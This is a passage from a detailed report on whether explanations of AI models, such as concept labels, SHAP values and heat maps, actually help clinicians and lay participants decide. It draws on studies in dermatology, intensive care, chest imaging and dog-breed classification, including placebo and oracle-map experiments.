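The participants were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Most diagnosed the same 15 images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. In the first round, they worked without AI and had to justify each diagnosis by choosing signs from the list and marking them. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation.

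| | No AI | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis raised clinicians' accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Adding the explanation raised it by about 1 more, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Because all the clinicians went through the rounds in the same order, this small gain may partly come from seeing the lesions again.

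Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25 per cent and their trust in the AI by 17.52 per cent, and both effects were statistically clear. The average scores rose less than these percentages suggest, from about 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. This is probably because the group averaged the percentage change for each image, which gives extra weight to rises from low scores. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100 and −50 per cent, which average +25 per cent even though the mean score is still 3.

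Extra trust is useful if clinicians place it in the right predictions. The explanations showed whether the evidence for a sign was strong or weak, but clinicians trusted the AI's high-confidence predictions (6.95) and low-confidence predictions (6.96) almost equally. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often once they saw explanations. Their agreement with its mistakes rose by about 5 points too, but that rise was not statistically significant.

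### The eye-tracking study

The same group later found a clearer benefit. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose eight melanomas and eight nevi, first with only the AI's diagnosis and again at least two weeks later with its explanations too. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (P = 0.013). With 16 lesions, each additional correct diagnosis adds 6.25 points, so the 2.8-point gain is a little under half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

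A webcam recorded the eye movements of most participants, and their accuracy rose by 3.2 points. The 25 who wore a dedicated eye tracker gained 2.3 points, which was not significant in a group of that size. All the dermatologists again saw the explanations last, and none diagnosed the lesions without AI, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped compared with the advice.

The group suggests that explanations might have helped more this time because the classifier was more accurate, participants did not have to rate their trust and confidence, and the software showed only its highest-confidence explanation.

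The new network has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs so that it can learn from photographs without annotations. The diagnosis therefore no longer has to follow from the signs, as the two-sign rule required it to. The network could diagnose melanoma because of something not on the list of signs and still display "grey patterns" beside its answer.

The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. Dermatologists made more fixations (brief pauses of the gaze on one point) when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed. They averaged 19.6 against 14.2 without explanations, and 22.7 against 16.7 with them. They evidently examined the cases they disagreed on more closely, but disagreement made about the same difference with or without an explanation. The higher counts with explanations may mean only that there was more on the screen to look at. Chanda and colleagues point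 out that eye tracking cannot show why somebody looked at something.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Suppose melanomas had a faint texture that no dermatologist had noticed and that often occurred with grey patterns. A network trained on the list might use the texture to detect grey patterns, but its explanation would read "grey patterns". If the texture lay outside the dermatologists' outlines, the map penalty would penalize the network for using it. In lesions that had the texture but none of the listed melanoma signs, the annotations would train the network to report nothing.

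Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives up the chance to recognise patterns that humans do not observe. They consider this trade-off worthwhile for melanoma, where mistakes are dangerous and doctors need explanations they can verify.

Experts could still learn something from a concept bottleneck model about the signs they already know. DeGrave describes versions in which the last step is a simple statistical model that learns how much each sign should count. If such a model gave grey patterns three times the weight that dermatologists give them, dermatologists could test that weighting on new lesions without learning any new terms. They can't learn such weights from the 2024 system, because it only checks whether two melanoma signs are present.

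The system can add information about the lesion in front of the doctor. Dermatologists may share a list of signs and still apply it differently. When two clinicians in the 2024 study explained the same image, the signs they chose had an average Dice overlap of only 0.28. The overlap between clinicians and the AI was almost the same, at 0.27, so the AI will often name a sign that a particular doctor did not choose. When she looks inside the border, she may find grey patterns that she had missed and that are relevant to the patient, or she may find only a shadow, which gives her a reason to doubt the AI's diagnosis.

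Many clinicians disagreed with the AI's most common explanation for a nevus, "melanoma simulator", which was the list's label for harmless moles that resemble melanoma. The network used it so often because one of the annotating dermatologists had chosen it for most of the nevi. For melanomas, clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more when its signs matched their own (a correlation of 0.23), but for nevi the correlation was slightly negative.

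It is less clear whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice. In the 2024 study, explanations did not reduce agreement with the AI's mistakes, and the eye-tracking study found no significant difference between the two conditions when the AI was wrong. Neither study tested participants afterwards on new lesions without the AI, so it is also unknown whether a dermatologist who had missed a sign would notice it the next time.

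### Asking dermatologists what changed

Experts can also supply the names after the classifier has been trained. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five existing skin-lesion classifiers this way, two of them from smartphone apps. The journal version is titled *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

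For each classifier, the group trained an image generator to alter photographs until the classifier's output changed. From each original, the generator made two similar versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined these pairs without knowing how each version had been classified or which classifier was involved. They judged which picture looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words, with no list to choose from. In total, they examined thousands of images.

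The cues they named ranged from textbook signs of melanoma to apparent accidents of photography:

| Cue | Medical standing | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Accepted sign | More malignant, with one exception |
| Atypical network of pigment | Accepted sign | More malignant for three classifiers |
| More colours in the lesion | Accepted sign | Usually more malignant |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Accepted sign | More malignant for some classifiers |
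| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Debatable; may reflect sun exposure | Differs by classifier |
| Hair | Debatable; may indicate the part of the body | Usually more benign in dermatoscope images |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Debatable; may indicate age or the part of the body | More benign for two classifiers |
| Pinker image | Almost certainly irrelevant | Differs by classifier |

The exception was ModelDerm, which treated darker lesions as more benign in photographs taken through a dermatoscope. Its developers had trained it only on photographs from ordinary cameras.

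DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint separately by digitally shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. A heat map would probably have missed this cue, because it highlights particular places and a tint covers the whole picture.

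Like the pen marks in the earlier example, the tint is information only about the model, though it is a useful warning to anyone who relies on a phone app in unusual lighting. The brown spots and skin grooves might also be information about melanoma if they reflect a patient's risk, but the audit did not test that.

Scanoma, the classifier whose judgements agreed best with the dermatologists', was not the most accurate, which is another reason to be careful about treating agreement with experts as a measure of quality.

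Letting the dermatologists describe differences freely was less limiting than giving them a fixed list, but they could still report only differences they noticed and could put into words. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have obscured patterns peculiar to AI. The generator can also change several things at once. When it darkened the skin around a lesion, for example, the researchers could not tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting.

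### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that human words are the wrong starting point. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human counterpart and others match ours only roughly. Using a familiar word hides the mismatch. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would prefer a new name, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

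When Chanda and colleagues' network labels a mole with "grey patterns", it has detected whatever best predicts that dermatologists would choose that label. This may be close to what dermatologists mean by the term, but the shared name doesn't guarantee that it is.

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts. In a small demonstration, they trained a new word to stand for the kind of answer that the language model Gemma itself rates highly. Gemma rated the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when prompts asked for extremely good answers in this sense, and 3.2 when prompts asked for the opposite. The word had some of the intended effect on Gemma, but the experiment did not measure whether people understood the concept any better. The paper uses ordinary words such as "effusive" to describe one of the resulting answers, a tiramisu recipe.

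They also concede that existing language may be able to describe any concept, if only at great length. This considerably weakens the argument. The rule that Biederman and Shiffrar learned from a chick sexer was new to the novices, but it needed only common words to describe whether a bead bulges or lies flat. The dermatologists' list is also full of technical signs described by combining simpler words, such as "parallel lines on ridges". Limiting explanations to the 18 signs on that list is far more restrictive than limiting them to English.

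However, experts can only describe a pattern if somebody can see it, and this may be the real obstacle. DeGrave notes that AI can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical scan, and that researchers have not found a clear basis for this. People might be able to learn the features involved. But if the features resemble adversarial perturbations, which are image changes that people can't see but that strongly affect a classifier, naming them would not let a doctor spot them by eye.

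The best evidence that experts can learn a machine's unnamed concepts comes from chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself, and taught them to four top grandmasters through example positions rather than named features. All four became better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world championship title, so they were about as hard to teach as any experts could be. With only four participants, the study shows that such learning is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether it would carry over to medicine. The method was also quite different from feature attribution, since the grandmasters studied whole positions rather than scores for individual pieces or squares.

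### Checking an explanation in unfamiliar terms

An expert can't check an explanation that uses terms she doesn't know. Suppose a dermatologist's software labels the lower left of a mole as strong "pattern M7". She doesn't know what M7 looks like, so she can't confirm that it is there or object that it is only a hair. She can only follow the advice or ignore it, and the label is no more useful to her than a mark on the photograph. Chanda and colleagues chose familiar signs largely for this reason.

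Hewitt and colleagues would judge a new word by whether people can communicate something useful with it, and they acknowledge that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. That test may be good enough for controlling a language model, where the user sees at once whether the answer has improved. A dermatologist gets no such immediate feedback about a mole. If M7 misleads her, she may find out only from a biopsy or from a melanoma she left in place.

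The objection is much weaker in research than in a clinic. Researchers could show dermatologists many moles with and without M7, test whether they can recognise it in new photographs, and check whether it matches biopsy results. If dermatologists learned to see M7 and it predicted melanoma, they could add it to their list and argue about it like any other sign. If they never learned to see it, the pattern might still improve a classifier's diagnoses, but doctors would have to judge the classifier by its accuracy.

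## Clinicians shown SHAP values or heat maps beside a model's advice

Many clinical models work from tables rather than images, with a row for each patient and a column for each named measurement, such as age or heart rate. Explanations of these models avoid the problem of the unfamiliar "pattern M7", because a doctor can read the label of every feature. The most common explanations use SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values from game theory (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*).

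### Dividing a prediction between two features

A Shapley value is one player's share of what a team earns together. In SHAP the players are the features and the earnings are the model's output. The software works out how much the output changes when a feature joins each possible group of the others, then takes a weighted average of those changes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

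Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set of features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output given only the features in $S$. The fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$ when all the features are added one at a time in random order.

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the features outside $S$ need stand-in values. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) uses the values of an average healthy patient, because a blood pressure reading indicates risk only when it differs from the typical value.

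A short example uses the function from the start of the report, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + 3x_1$, with the same input (1, 2) and baseline (0, 0).

| Known features | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | (1, 0) | 3 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 2) | 5 |

With two features, every weight in the formula is one half, so the shares are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(3-0) + \tfrac12(5-0) = 4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(5-3) = 1.$$

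The Shapley values match the integrated gradients scores. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the output at the baseline. The baseline output here is zero, so they add up to the prediction of 5.

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have it together with two other properties. A missing feature must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. As with integrated gradients, the scores still depend on the choice of baseline. Lundberg and Lee's own definition replaces the single baseline with an average of the output over the values that the missing features could take, given the known ones. Software can usually only approximate this average. The number of groups of features doubles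 with each new feature and passes a million at 20, so programs tend to sample the groups.

The theorem doesn't make the scores any more informative about how the model works. The function $g(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1 + 0.5x_2$ also gives 5 at the input (1, 2), with the same shares of 4 and 1. Yet if a treatment brought $x_1$ down to zero, $f$ would predict 0 and $g$ would predict 1. For another patient with the values (1, 4), the share of $x_1$ under $f$ rises from 4 to 5 although $x_1$ has not changed, while under $g$ it stays at 4. A researcher could notice this interaction by plotting the scores of many patients, but a clinician could not see it in one patient's bar chart.

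### Columns that people named in advance

SHAP cannot reveal a clinical sign that nobody has recorded, because people chose and named every column before they trained the model. Anything new must be in the size or direction of a score, or in how one column changes the effect of another.

SHAP values and heat maps often show clinicians nothing new. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many of the cardiovascular staff who looked at SHAP charts felt that the charts fitted their clinical experience. One clinician, who expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, said of the chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* describes a model for detecting thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. The model relied mainly on voltages and wave shapes that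 cardiologists already use, and the paper calls this agreement "reassuring".

Sometimes the weight a model gives a variable is surprising. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how Deasy and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care without first selecting the variables. A visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. An intensive care nurse could easily explain why, but she could not have said beforehand that the model relied on it. Knowing this about the model matters because its predictions could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed.

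*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* comes closer to providing information about the world. Weight regain, body mass index and long-term blood sugar were prominent in its SHAP rankings, much as five clinicians expected. So were snacking and how often patients ate, which standard scores such as DiaRem do not normally include. Somebody must already have thought these habits worth recording, so only their importance could be new. The researchers studied a small group of patients from one hospital and treat the rankings as hypotheses.

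A heat map can highlight a feature that isn't a named input variable, but the doctor has to name it. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, a network learned to tell men from women by their electrocardiograms. Two practising physicians independently reviewed a sample of the heat maps, and neither could find a feature of the trace that consistently matched the highlighted areas. If the network had found a real difference between the sexes, the maps did not help the physicians describe it.

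### Scores compared with a doctor's own reasons

Attribution scores can also be turned into sentences, which are easier to compare with what a doctor would say. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) used templates to turn the output of LIME and other methods into written arguments, which medical users rated. The arguments based on attributions received the best overall ratings, but the users' own explanations followed patterns very similar to the templates. Doctors evidently already argue by listing findings that support a diagnosis, so this form was familiar to them. The researchers concluded that the arguments needed to be more specific to the case.

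Comparisons of this kind have to separate an explanation's content from its format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. SHAP probably seemed weaker because participants preferred reading sentences. If doctors preferred a colleague's written reasons to a SHAP chart, format could be part of the cause, even if both cited the same findings.

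### Doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured whether explanations change what doctors do, which ratings do not show. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each saw 16 written cases on a computer, all describing patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For each case, the doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

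Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no help, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the dose suggested by a system called AI Clinician, and that dose with an explanation showing how important each variable had been. The table gives the average distance between the doctors' doses and those that doctors without help chose for the same patients.

| | Other doctors' doses | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
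|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid (ml per hour) | 70 | 90 | 85 |
| Change in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestion changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. Doctors took 79 seconds per case with the suggestion alone and 83 with the explanation, a difference well within chance, so they can't have spent long studying the explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses had no statistically significant effect. Nagendran and colleagues caution against comparing the two effects directly, because the peers' doses were real prescriptions and differed in size from the AI's. The peers' doses also came without reasons, so the experiment does not show how a colleague's explanation would have compared with the AI's.

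The doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, averaging 2.22 out of 5 among trainees and 1.97 among senior doctors. Doctors who found them more useful did not follow the AI's doses more closely. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that questionnaires given to clinical experts are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

The explanations had no effect, possibly because the suggestion alone had already moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go, or because a list of important variables is too thin an explanation. Several participants also complained that the variables did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox in this. AI is useful partly because it can find patterns that clinicians do not see, but clinicians who judge an explanation by its plausibility will probably not be persuaded by such a pattern.

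### Accepting advice and deciding well

Nagendran and colleagues measured influence on the dose, not whether treatment improved. Sepsis has no agreed best dose, so they could not score the prescriptions as right or wrong. A move towards a harmful suggestion would count as much as a move towards a good one.

When the right answer is known, a doctor's acceptance of a model's advice can be seen to rise while her accuracy falls. In an invented example, a model chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. She is correct in the 60 cases where she accepts a right answer and the 10 where she rejects a wrong one, or 70 in total. With explanations, she accepts 65 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones, so her acceptance rises from 70 to 85 per cent and her accuracy falls from 70 to 65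 per cent.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports average agreement of 0.63 with an AI's advice when people saw each feature's contribution, compared with 0.42 for a standard clinical checklist. Agreement was higher still, at 0.76, when people saw examples of similar cases. Feature contributions did no better than a description of the model's performance, which gives no reasons for the individual case. The comparison with the checklist changed both the source of the advice and the explanation, so the attributions do not explain all of the rise from 0.42.

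Trials that use only correct advice have a related weakness. Anything that persuades participants to accept the advice will raise their accuracy, and they have no wrong advice to catch. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received correct diagnoses, with or without marks on the image, that were labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. Accuracy was highest when the advice had marks and the AI label. Physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited most, as one would expect if the marks mostly showed people where a specialist would look.

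### The explanation's share of the benefit

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these examined how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six, and made it worse in two. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and the explanations were of many kinds, not only attributions. Still, if explanations had a large and dependable benefit, more of the studies would probably have found one.

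Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable count in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, 37 of them with attribution methods. They class 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions as positive. However, the comparison group in some of those studies had no AI at all, so the count mixes the effect of the explanations with that of the advice that came with them.

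In one of the 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the prediction and 88.5 per cent with both. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant. The conditions also came in a fixed order, as in the dermatologists' studies. In their eye-tracking study of dermatologists, Chanda and colleagues did find a significant gain with explanations, though 20 of the 76 participants did worse with them.

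*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared predictions with and without explanations in separate groups, which removes the problem of order. Clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first without help and then with an AI's predictions. One group also received saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. The support had a limited effect on diagnosis overall, and participants considered it especially useful where it agreed with their own reasoning.

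The effect on mistakes is less clear. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and two in which explanations of wrong advice lowered their trust or understanding, as one would hope. In a study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58 per cent of comparisons between methods, yet they followed the model in 86 per cent of the cases it had deliberately been made to get wrong. Without a comparison group that saw no explanation, we can't tell how much of this compliance the explanations caused. In another study in their review, of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations made the system harder to understand and did not raise trust, and diagnostic accuracy fell.

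Other evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately varied whether the advice was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones than clinicians who did not. Jackson and colleagues also mention a study in which explanations helped experts, but not non-experts, when the AI was uncertain. Experts may be better at seeing when a highlighted finding is irrelevant to the patient.

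### Short studies and artificial cases

Most of these experiments give doctors little time to learn how to use the explanations. A doctor reads about a patient on a screen, has nobody to ask, and may be seeing a SHAP chart for the first time. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their written cases left out how a real patient changes over time and responds to treatment. A doctor who worked with one model for months might learn that it gives too much weight to a single abnormal blood test, but an hour-long study would not capture this. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics.

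But explanations may look more useful in a quiet experiment than they would on a ward. In the workshops behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians who examined a model that predicted heart attacks said that LIME charts would take too long to interpret where decisions have to be quick. Ud Din and colleagues describe a live trial in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. The trial tested predictions and maps together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the maps, but it gives no sign of a benefit in real clinics that did not appear in the vignettes.

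Clinicians might get more from explanations with more training. One clinician in the cardiovascular study said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and a brief explanation cleared up most participants' confusion about the charts. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* warns that clinicians without training can misinterpret SHAP. But a doctor who reads the bars correctly still can't tell $f$ from $g$ in the earlier example, because one patient's scores don't show how they differ. The few studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that looked at clinicians' knowledge of AI found that it either had no effect on their performance or harmed it. These findings only partly answer the objection that training might help, because general knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for months of practice with one particular model.

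Longer contact can also change what clinicians ask for. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers first gave clinicians the predictions with no explanation, to see what they would ask. The clinicians wanted something they could compare with their own judgement, although the developers had assumed they would want to know about the system's inner workings. For one infant, the system's estimates for each five-second stretch of video stayed mostly below the 35 per cent cut-off until the end. A clinician can replay those last seconds and judge the movements herself.

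## Dog breeds and other tests of whether attribution maps help people decide

Clinical experiments are usually small, and the right decision is often uncertain. Photographs of animals and everyday objects have known labels, and hundreds of people can judge them online. Researchers have used these photographs to test attribution maps on a larger scale and against stricter controls, including maps that contain no information about the model.

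### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Each person saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence in that label. Half worked on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and half on Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds. The classifier, ResNet-34, was right on only about 73 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so it made many more mistakes than current networks do.

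One group had only the label and the confidence score. Every other group also saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks a small set of pixels that keeps the score for the label as high as possible
- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in the photograph and never consults the classifier
- the three nearest neighbours, meaning the training photographs with the same label that the classifier represents most similarly to the new one.

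The classifier had labelled a third of the test images correctly and another third wrongly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Its last two columns cover only unaltered photographs of dogs.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
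| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Salient object | 72.1 | 61.7 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or salient-object maps. The three kinds of map, including extremal perturbation, did not differ significantly from one another. On dogs, people shown extremal perturbation maps or nearest neighbours were significantly less accurate than people shown only the confidence score. Grad-CAM lowered accuracy by about one point, which was not significant. The paper's main finding, that attribution maps make people less accurate on dog breeds, therefore comes mainly from extremal perturbation, one of the two attribution methods it tested.

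People lost much of their accuracy by accepting labels too readily. The label was wrong on two-thirds of the images, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, better than any group did on dogs. On the unaltered dog photographs, people accepted 67 per cent of labels when shown only the confidence score and 73 per cent when shown extremal perturbation maps or nearest neighbours. Those shown maps or neighbours therefore missed more of the wrong labels, though they also confirmed more of the right ones.

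In ordinary use, most labels are right, so readiness to accept them does less harm. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the mix in the original collections. On dogs, the nearest-neighbour group then scored highest, at 82.9 per cent. A simple rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is at least 0.5 scored 81.1 per cent, and the groups with confidence scores or heat maps all did worse than that rule. The classifier labels about 71 per cent of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence. People with nearest neighbours accepted 97.5 per cent of these labels, compared with 86.7 per cent for people with confidence scores, and this difference alone adds about 7.7 points to the nearest-neighbour group's score.

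Heat maps looked more useful for everyday objects. After the same reweighting, the confidence rule scored 80.8 per cent on ImageNet, while people shown the confidence score reached 84.8 per cent and people shown heat maps reached up to 88.8 per cent. But people shown salient-object maps also beat the rule by at least 6 points, which suggests that much of this benefit did not require information about the classifier.

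The contrast was similar for adversarial images. On everyday objects, people did best with nearest neighbours, catching 75 per cent of the errors. On dogs, they did best with the confidence score alone, because any added explanation tended to make them agree with the wrong label.

### What a map marks on a dog

According to Nguyen and colleagues, heat maps of dogs often highlight a broad region of the body rather than a feature that would explain the label. The bird classifiers' maps had the same fault. Most people would look at the face of a supposed Gordon setter without a map, and a map that highlights the face doesn't show them how the breed differs from a similar one.

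The results with salient-object maps support this explanation. A program with no access to the classifier produced these maps, yet people did about as well with them as with Grad-CAM on both collections. *Feature salience* (2026) suggests why the two kinds of map might be interchangeable. It compared classifiers trained on images in which a watermark predicted the class, images in which it did not, and images without watermarks. All the attribution methods gave watermarks high importance however the classifier had been trained, and most produced maps that closely resembled the output of a simple edge filter. If a map mainly marks whatever stands out in a picture, it will usually mark what people have already noticed.

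Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps that located the object well were more helpful. For each correctly labelled photograph, they compared the maps with boxes people had drawn around the object, much as the CheXlocalize researchers used radiologists' outlines. The overlap was a poor guide to people's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and almost none in the other cases.

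The participants were not dog experts, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the maps' value to such experts is unknown. People given Grad-CAM did no better on breeds they said they knew (60.8 per cent) than on unfamiliar ones (60.3 per cent), but recognising a breed's name falls far short of expertise. In a separate test on ImageNet, the participants were 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.7 per cent and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68 per cent, so knowing how the method works did not obviously make its maps more useful.

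### Placebo explanations

Comparing people who see an explanation with people who see none cannot show whether the explanation's content helped, because people might look more carefully when there is more on the screen, or pick up some other clue from the display. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) therefore gave some participants a placebo, a bar chart of random importance scores that looked exactly like the real charts.

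In the experiment, 796 participants compared pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate on the test. Participants saw charts of each model's most important features and chose the model they thought would do better. The charts showed either SHAP explanations of a complex model or the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two simple linear models. In the "sparse" version, the data had eight extra features, most of them categorical.

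| Scores shown | Standard data | Sparse data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Participants given the placebo answered correctly 60.2 per cent of the time on the sparse data, although its random scores contain no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the prediction error shown on the screen, despite instructions not to. Choosing the model with the lower error would have given the right answer in six of the ten sparse comparisons and five of the ten standard ones, close to the placebo results.

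SHAP's 69.5 per cent on sparse data was about 9 points above the placebo and almost 20 points above a coin toss. On the standard data, SHAP beat the placebo by only 3 points, and ridge regression on sparse data did 13.5 points worse than random scores. SHAP probably helped on one version of the task, but less than a study without a placebo would have suggested.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applied the same idea to written explanations. Participants used the features, SHAP values and performance figures to judge how large a model's error was. Some also read a text about the prediction, and others unknowingly read a placebo, a text written for a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0 per cent without a text, 47.9 with the real one and 45.8 with the placebo, differences well within chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the real text and to 3.90 with the placebo, though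 the rise with the placebo narrowly missed statistical significance.

Some recent studies measure opinions instead of performance. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that 65 participants found maps from a new training method more sufficient and trustworthy. Like the intensive care doctors' ratings, these opinions are weak evidence of whether the maps help people decide.

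### An explanation built to give the answer

When a map fails to help, the attribution method may be at fault. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to rule this out in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* by using an "oracle", an artificial map that they drew by simple rules to point to the correct answer.

They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and kept 42 in the analysis. In one task, participants saw 32 examples of how two models behaved and then judged which model was more likely to classify each new image correctly. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from mislabelled photographs and mostly detected cars. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

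For the choice between models, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if the model predicted a bus or train, and another object otherwise. If both models gave the same answer, the more confident one got a brighter highlight. Participants could always identify the correct choice by comparing the two highlights. Some participants saw maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the test questions. The other method besides Grad-CAM was SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over slightly noisy copies of an image.

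| Map | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
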